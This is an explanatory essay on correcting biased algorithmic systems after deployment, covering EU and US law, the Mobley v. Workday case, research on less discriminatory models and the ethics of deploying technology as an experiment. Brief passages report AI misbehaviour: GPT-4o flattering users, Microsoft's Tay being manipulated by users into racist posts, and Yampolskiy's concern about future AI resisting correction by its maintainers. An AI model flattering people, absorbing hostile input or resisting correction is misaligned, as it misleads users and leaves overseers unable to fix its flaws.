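The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU adopted the omnibus on 8 July 2026 to postpone the duties.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the articles on monitoring and incident reports |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
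| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The omnibus delayed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so the articles on monitoring and incident reports already formally apply. But the delayed sections define which systems are high-risk and contain the duties to correct faults and limit feedback loops. In December 2026, a vendor of hiring software therefore has few practical obligations under these parts of the Act.

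Systems already on the market when the main duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. This gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A vendor can stay outside the Act while selling a biased hiring model unchanged, but may have to comply in full if it rebuilds the model around a better label. Only systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030. The EU's older laws against direct and indirect discrimination apply throughout, so an employer that uses the biased model can still lose in court.

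### Changes that need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of software for hiring, credit and benefits generally do this themselves. Under Article 43, they must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that they did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

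A deployer that makes such a change takes on all the duties of a provider, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*. An employer that retrains a vendor's model to remove a bias might therefore have to monitor the model and report incidents itself. Asking the vendor to make the correction would be safer but may take longer.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. They do not need a new assessment for changes the provider described in the first one.

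The United States has a similar procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

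Suppose a manufacturer sells software that recognises skin conditions from photographs. Its plan might let it adjust the threshold at a new hospital after a test on 2,000 local cases, as long as the detection rate does not fall by more than 1 percentage point in any age group. If the adjustment passes, the manufacturer can release it without waiting for the FDA. If a hospital wants the software to recognise a disease outside its approved use, the manufacturer has to apply again.

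The requirement to test each age group is essential because a plan based only on average performance could allow advance approval of adjustments like those that widened the gap between men and women in Davis and colleagues' pneumonia model.

Advance approval also works only for problems that somebody has foreseen. A plan for adjusting thresholds would not have allowed the developers of Optum's health software to replace cost as the outcome it predicted. The FDA procedure also does not cover software for hiring or welfare.

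### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. According to the order, disparate-impact liability puts employers under suspicion whenever groups have different outcomes, even if everyone had the same opportunity. On this view, employers protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race, and so commit the discrimination that civil-rights law is meant to prevent. In June 2026, the Justice Department went further by interpreting employment law narrowly.

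Critics reply that a president cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Workers can still sue under that law without the government's help. Critics also deny that the doctrine requires racial balance, because an employer may keep a rule that is necessary for the job, however unequal the results.

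The government's concern has some basis, since a company that cares only about passing the four-fifths rule could choose people by race until it passes. But many corrections, such as giving Optum's health software a new label to predict, don't involve choosing people by race.

Even where the statutes remain in force, the retreat makes applicants who sue less likely to get support from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the commission supported Derek Mobley early in his case against Workday, citing its own guidance on AI, which was later deleted.

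### State rules

California's civil-rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. When someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that ran one good test before launch and ignored a later disparity would therefore have a weaker defence than one that kept testing and made corrections.

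Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law also forbids employers to use postcodes as stand-ins for protected traits.

Connecticut's SB 5, signed in May 2026, bars employers from using their reliance on automated technology as a defence against a discrimination claim. This rule took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills adds that the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but that such testing does not guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose what a tool is for and which kinds of data it uses.

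Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026, before the 2024 law's main duties took effect. Mills says the replacement requires developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, but that was the central duty of the 2024 law, so the description may be out of date.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether job applicants can hold the vendor of a hiring system responsible, not just the employers who use it. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's software discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined.

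On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities by using stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that she let the plaintiffs rely on California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove that the software discriminates, but does not establish that it does.

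Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This is a weaker answer to the claim about stand-ins than it would be to an accusation that the software uses disability as an input, because a system that treats an unbroken career as a qualification can put people who have been ill at a disadvantage.

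The age claim faces a separate legal obstacle. Workday argued in early 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases. Lin rejected that reading, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reject the claim.

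On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes and links to both filings. Members of the collective must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each client decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

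Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it. The missing data could decide the claim, because the plaintiffs have to prove that the software treats older people unfairly. The lack of an analysis does not show that it treats them fairly.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and almost 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about whether the software made rejection more likely, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Equal rejection rates for similar applicants across the two groups of employers would be strong evidence that it did not.

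Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, which few rejected applicants can afford.

### Corrections that use a protected trait

In the United States, it is usually illegal for an employer that finds a disparity to reduce it by lowering the threshold for the group that does worse. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is not settled whether every hiring algorithm is a "test" in this sense, but software like pymetrics', which scores applicants on games, looks very much like one.

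The leading case on such corrections is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. The city would have needed strong evidence that it would lose such a lawsuit to justify its decision.

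The court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By this reasoning, an employer takes less legal risk if it uses this year's records to redesign its software for next year's applicants than if it changes the results of people it has already scored.

How a correction is made matters legally, as well as when. Separate thresholds require using a person's race or sex at the moment of decision, while choosing a better label or removing career gaps from the inputs does not. Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, falls in between because it uses group membership in training but not in scoring. American courts have given little guidance on it. Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), members of a majority group who challenge such a correction have had to meet the same standard of proof as anyone else.

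European law has a similar tension. Article 4a allows an organisation to process data on ethnicity to correct a bias, but the ban on direct discrimination still applies to the resulting decisions. EU law permits "positive action" in favour of a disadvantaged group only within limits.

### Showing that a fairer system was available

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps that an American disparate-impact case can have. The plaintiff first shows a disparity. The company can then show that its system serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the need equally well with less disparity. For age claims, however, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An alternative model with less disparity would therefore be less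 help to the applicants suing Workday collectively over age discrimination than to those who allege race or sex discrimination.

With software, a less discriminatory alternative often exists, because equally accurate models can select different people. Laufer and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on random samples of a standard data set and picked the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. As they increased the number of versions to 100, the chosen model's disparity on new data fell on average, and the model remained as useful.

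They also calculated when accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable. They define a lender's utility as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ is the relative cost of approving bad ones. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and BR₁ and BR₂ the share of good borrowers in each group, with BR₁ the higher. An alternative with no disparity and at least the same utility exists if the current model's utility is no higher than

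*U** = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group 1 and 400 in group 2 would repay, and λ is 1. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, with a utility of 1 and a gap of 20 percentage points. To close the gap, the lender could refuse 200 good borrowers from group 1. It would then approve 80 per cent of all good borrowers and no bad ones, so its utility would be 0.8, which is *U**.

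A real model that approves 75 per cent of good borrowers and 25 per cent of bad ones has a utility of only 0.5, so its owner cannot claim that an equal alternative is mathematically impossible. But the calculation assumes that someone can select borrowers by whether they will repay, so it does not prove that anyone could build the alternative from application forms.

Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, so a company might also object that the search would take too much computing power. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about the applicants could efficiently find a model that is almost as good.

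It is harder to say whether plaintiffs may propose an alternative model using data from the system's operation, which the company did not have when it chose its own model. These data have the selective labels problem, and a plaintiff can also tailor a model to them. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people in the old data who repaid, plus everyone who applied after the launch. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how an alternative could reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, and to be wary if it is much more complex than the original.

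A company may have had no way to identify even a sound alternative in advance. Suppose a lender tests two equally accurate models, each with a gap of 5 percentage points, and picks one at random. After a year, the chosen model has a gap of 9 points, while the other would have had a gap of 4 on the same applicants. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should consider only the data available before launch when deciding whether the lender did wrong, but all the data when deciding what the lender must do from now on. They acknowledge that this leaves a tension between blaming a company fairly and improving its decisions.

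The wording of American employment law suggests a way to reduce that tension. At the third step, an employer is liable if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative. An employer has not refused a better model that it could not have known about, but it arguably has if it keeps its old model after seeing the evidence from a year's use. Lending falls under other statutes, but the same reasoning would count against Upstart's refusal to change its model.

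## Whether deployed systems should stay open to change

American employment law may penalise a firm that keeps its old model after a better one turns up, and European law will require providers to correct high-risk systems that discriminate. Both assume that a system in use should stay open to change. The argument for that assumption runs as follows:

1. Some of a system's discriminatory effects become knowable only once it is in use.
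2. People can detect these effects in use.
3. They can then change the system in ways that reduce the harm without doing equal harm elsewhere.
4. Correcting the system is better than withdrawing it or never deploying it.
5. Developers should therefore build a system's goal and code so that people can revise them.

Buyl and De Bie share much of this view. They note that some biases arise only after deployment and conclude that the fairness of AI systems should "constantly be open to analysis and criticism".

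In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives a more general reason to keep deployed systems open to change. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, society depends on it and change is hard. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust it. The more common response to the dilemma is to try to predict the effects earlier, but he argues that some effects always come as a surprise and that prediction tends to focus attention on dramatic but unlikely scenarios.

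### Learning from people who did not volunteer

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) reject the convenient excuse that nobody could have known, using an adapted legal maxim, "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Developers who cannot predict what their software will do know that they cannot, and they are putting other people at risk.

Developers could also have found much of the discrimination described in earlier sections before launch. Optum could have compared its cost predictions with patients' health, and Amsterdam had the figures that showed its threshold was too low. But no test on older records could have revealed how the pandemic would affect sepsis alerts. Some effects cannot be known in advance, but that does not excuse anyone from looking for the rest.

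When a harmful effect can't be known in advance, somebody has to be the first to suffer it. Critics object that "fix it later" makes the public test subjects. Van de Poel accepts that description. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it, and regards introducing it as an experiment on society. He quotes a 2007 European expert group, which saw serious ethical issues if citizens were "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects".

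Medical researchers ask for informed consent, and a 1983 textbook on engineering ethics proposed the same for new technology. Van de Poel doubts this can work. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, a single refusal could block something that benefits many people, and the information needed for consent may not exist yet. He instead derives 16 conditions from the principles behind medical research codes. The table lists some of them, with invented examples for hiring software.

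| Condition | Example for hiring software |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | The vendor has already tested on old applications and run a silent trial |
| Someone monitors the experiment and is willing to adapt or stop it | The employer compares selection rates by group and can go back to manual screening |
| The experiment grows in deliberate steps | The employer starts with one type of job |
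| A democratically legitimate body approves it | A regulator permits this use |
| The subjects know about it, can influence it and can withdraw | Applicants can ask for a person to read their form |
| Harm is reversible, or the subjects receive compensation | The employer reconsiders people it wrongly rejected |

Many deployed systems would fail on the last two rows. Most rejected applicants never learn that software scored them, and someone who needs welfare to pay the rent cannot realistically withdraw. Compensation is unusual, although some kidney patients had lost waiting time restored.

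Defenders of deployment can reply that relying on the people whom software replaces is also a kind of experiment. Nobody asked applicants to St George's whether they agreed to be judged by biased selectors. This is a good reason not to treat human decisions as a safe default, but it doesn't justify deploying software without meeting the conditions.

*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* adds that introducing a technology counts as an experiment only if someone monitors the effects closely and can stop it. France's social security agency had never audited its welfare model for bias, so claimants bore the risk while the agency learned nothing about bias.

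### Correcting only what someone measures

Operators tend to correct the disparities they measure, and they usually choose the measure themselves. Buyl and De Bie cite a survey that found 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no decisions alone. A company can therefore choose the interpretation of fairness that best suits its business, which they call "ethics-shopping". It can also choose which groups to compare, and so overlook people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

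Vadlamani and colleagues argue that AI companies compete to release models quickly, so they focus on existing benchmarks and product metrics rather than on ways to understand long-term risks. Companies may then stop looking for other problems once a system does well on a familiar measure.

The best reply is to let other people choose what to measure, as journalists did with COMPAS and academic researchers did with Optum's software. But they needed data on race, and Buyl and De Bie warn that this need can become a reason for more surveillance of already disadvantaged people. Disclosing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity can also put them in danger.

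Discrimination by a deployed system is easiest to detect when it affects a large group whose traits are on record. For a small group, or a trait that people prefer to keep private, an operator may depend on complaints, which help only if somebody reads them and can act on them.

### Changes that undo earlier tests

Corrections such as Optum's new label and Smart Check's reweighting have had mixed results. Changing a system too often makes it harder to evaluate, even when each change succeeds, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

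Suppose hiring software screens 800 applicants from each of two groups every month. Detecting a difference between selection rates of 10 and 8 per cent takes roughly 3,200 people per group, so an auditor would need four months of data. If the vendor changes the model every month, no version runs long enough to test on live decisions. Pooling the months can hide differences within each version. If one version selects 10 per cent of group A and 8 per cent of group B, and the next does the reverse, the pooled rates are 9 per cent for both.

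Frequent changes also make findings hard to reproduce. If a provider updates an assistant after a researcher reports a bias in it, nobody can repeat the test unless the provider has kept the old version. Reuel and colleagues list both verifying systems that change and correcting them after deployment as open technical problems. Vadlamani and colleagues write that operators have to correct live systems quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model and favours smaller repairs.

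These are good arguments for making fewer changes and documenting them better. An operator can group minor changes into one release every few months, record which version made each decision, and rerun all its earlier tests on each new version. If the harm is urgent, the operator can often return to a version it has already tested, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

They are weaker arguments for never changing a system. Davis and colleagues left one version of each surgical model untouched for a decade, and some of the gaps between groups still grew. Even if the code stays the same, old test results may no longer hold because patients and hospitals change.

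### When to withdraw a system or ban a use

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to correction. Predictive optimization is the paper's term for software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. The researchers tested seven criticisms against eight uses and found that every criticism applied to every use, according to their summary on AI as Normal Technology. The criticisms include labels that do not match the real goal, distribution shift, and decisions that are hard to contest.

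Wang and colleagues argue that redesign cannot easily remove these flaws. They would therefore treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can justify it, and they offer critics 27 questions to ask. If they are right, an operator that keeps correcting flaws may be improving a system it should never have deployed.

Their result shows how common the flaws are, but not how much harm each one does or how much a correction can reduce that harm. Optum's software was trained on a badly mismatched label, yet replacing the label removed most of the measured disparity in a test on stored data. The case also supports their caution, because it is unclear whether the company ever sold the corrected version.

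Shifting the burden of proof is milder than a ban, since a developer can still make its case. Some uses may deserve a ban, and scoring welfare claimants for possible fraud is a strong candidate. Claimants cannot opt out, a wrong flag can delay money they live on, and the training data come from people who had already aroused suspicion. (Such a score is a borderline case of predictive optimization, because it estimates whether an application is sound now, not what the applicant will do later.)

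A ban on scoring would not end the investigations, though. Caseworkers would choose whom to investigate, and in Amsterdam their errors also affected some groups more than others. The agency could instead choose at random. That would treat everyone alike, but it would lead to many more needless investigations for each error found in an application. If 7 per cent of applications merited investigation, 93 out of every 100 random checks would be needless.

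Whether correcting a system is better than withdrawing it depends on what would replace it. Amsterdam lost little by shelving Smart Check, which hardly outperformed the city's caseworkers. But in the 2002 mortgage study, software treated minority applicants better than human underwriters did. A lender that withdrew such software over a correctable fault could leave those applicants worse off.

The prospect of correction can also keep a bad system running. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites work by Ben Green showing that rules requiring human oversight have repeatedly helped legitimise systems whose underlying problems remained. A promise to fix problems later could have the same effect. An operator can guard against this by deciding before launch, while it has little money and pride invested in the system, which findings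 would make it stop.

### Changes that people approve and changes that feedback makes

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) made an early case for building systems that people can revise. It sorts the ways AI might become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or through the system's changes to itself). One of the mistakes it lists is failing to make a system cooperate with its maintainers if they discover a design flaw after deployment and want to fix it. *The AI risk repository* (2024) based its own categories of cause and timing on this scheme, and the AI Incident Database now uses those categories.

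Yampolskiy was mainly worried about deliberately malicious AI and future systems that might resist being changed. A model that scores job applications cannot resist change. The obstacles are its vendor, its contract and the cost of replacing it, so keeping it open to change depends largely on who may alter the code and who pays. He also wrote little in his scheme about the most common change after deployment, a new population of applicants. This could count as an environmental cause, but his only example of one in a deployed system is a hardware fault or cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory.

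He also recognised that if people can improve a deployed system, they can also make it worse, for example by deliberately feeding it false information. Four months later, Microsoft's chatbot Tay showed how easily this could happen.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn how people talk. Its tagline was "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay analysed the tweets users sent it and incorporated their language. Some users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon denying the Holocaust and calling for Black people to be put in concentration camps. Microsoft shut it down after less than 24 hours. A week later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing, and it posted about drugs.

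The Tay case is relevant here because nobody at Microsoft had to approve what Tay learned before the public saw it. Microsoft had prepared filters, run studies with diverse users and stress-tested the software, but those precautions applied to Tay as it was at launch, before it changed. Tay is not a case of unintended discrimination, since the users meant to cause this harm and Tay made no decisions about anyone's job or benefits.

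Miller and colleagues argue that faults are harder to trace in software that rewrites itself in response to its users. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, so when users report an error, people who understand the code can find the cause and repair it. Self-modifying software keeps changing as it runs, and its developers may not know which interaction produced a fault. Miller and colleagues say Microsoft should have controlled what its chatbot Tay could learn from, recruited volunteers, and had staff watch it closely for at least the first day. They also call for review boards, like those for medical research, to examine all self-modifying software that interacts with the public.

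The boundary is less clear in current systems. OpenAI's staff approved the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but users' ratings had helped shape the update. A vendor that retrains a hiring model every year approves each version, even though earlier versions influenced the data. Human approval achieves little unless somebody compares the new version with the old one, group by group, before it affects anyone. Some automatic adjustments are defensible if people set narrow limits for them and test their effects on each group. Davis and colleagues' automatic adjustments depended only on calibration across all patients, and they widened one gap between men and women.

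### What people would give up for less bias

A correction can require giving up some privacy, accuracy or security. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (September 2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues asked 777 adults in the United States how they would weigh these aims. They recruited participants online in 2025 and randomly assigned each to one of four scenarios, in which software helped decide on prison sentences, job applications, mortgages or health insurance.

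Participants first rated decisions by people and by software. In hiring, 76 per cent found human decisions acceptable and 44 per cent found automated ones so. People also preferred human decisions on mortgages and prison sentences, but the two were almost level for insurance (49 and 48 per cent). Some participants objected to machines making decisions at all, an objection that correcting a system could not resolve. One wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

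Each participant then considered four trade-offs, with four options for each. To study bias without raising the subject of race or sex, the researchers described software that favoured people with brown hair. In the hiring scenario, the options ranged from software that strongly favoured them but was otherwise correct to software that favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect results. The table shows the share who chose one of the two less biased options, calculated from the published results.

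| Less bias at the expense of | Prison | Hiring | Mortgage | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Privacy: whether a person's data were used in training | 63% | 76% | 40% | 46% |
| Privacy: how many women were in the training data | 73% | 67% | 43% | 44% |
| Resistance to manipulation | 40% | 51% | 33% | 45% |

(For insurance, the detailed figures for the first privacy question imply 39 per cent instead of 46, which is still a minority.)

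Most participants put accuracy ahead of reducing bias in every scenario. Between 60 and 74 per cent also preferred accuracy to protection from manipulation, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. Of the choices in the table, only the one between reducing bias and protecting privacy varied significantly across scenarios.

Participants could eliminate the bias only by accepting highly incorrect results, so the results on accuracy do not show that people oppose real corrections. Many corrections, such as a better label for Optum's software, sacrifice far less accuracy. The wording may also have made the bias seem milder. Several participants thought it better to favour one group than to marginalise another, but when jobs are limited, favouring one group excludes others.

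The privacy results are hard to compare across scenarios because the private information was about mental health in the insurance scenario and a criminal record in the hiring one. Some participants thought employers should know about criminal records anyway, so they gave up little they valued when they chose less bias over more privacy.

Participants said they preferred resistance to manipulation because they saw manipulation as deliberate discrimination, and bias from training data as a technical flaw beyond anyone's control. That reasoning fails once an operator knows about the bias, because leaving it in place is then also a choice.

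### Who should set the revised goal

Bosri and colleagues want designers and regulators to pay more attention to people affected by automated decisions. But a survey is a poor way to choose a goal for a system that may discriminate against a minority, because the majority could sincerely vote for a biased system. One participant accepted such a system because "at least the algorithm provides correct [result] to everyone else". Buyl and De Bie also report that people's views on whether an algorithm is fair depend heavily on whether it decided in their favour.

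Operators know their systems best, but they bear any loss of accuracy or revenue and are seldom the ones discriminated against. Experts can say how a change would affect error rates, but not how much extra waiting or how many needless investigations a community should accept. Van de Poel therefore combines approval by a democratically legitimate body with safeguards against the majority. The people affected should be able to influence the experiment, and vulnerable people should either be left out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit from it.

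The public process that revised the kidney formula came closer to this than the private negotiation over Meta's advertisements. A legislature or regulator could set the limits just as openly, for example by ruling that no correction may leave every group worse off. The operator could then choose how to meet them and publish that choice so that the people it scores can challenge it.
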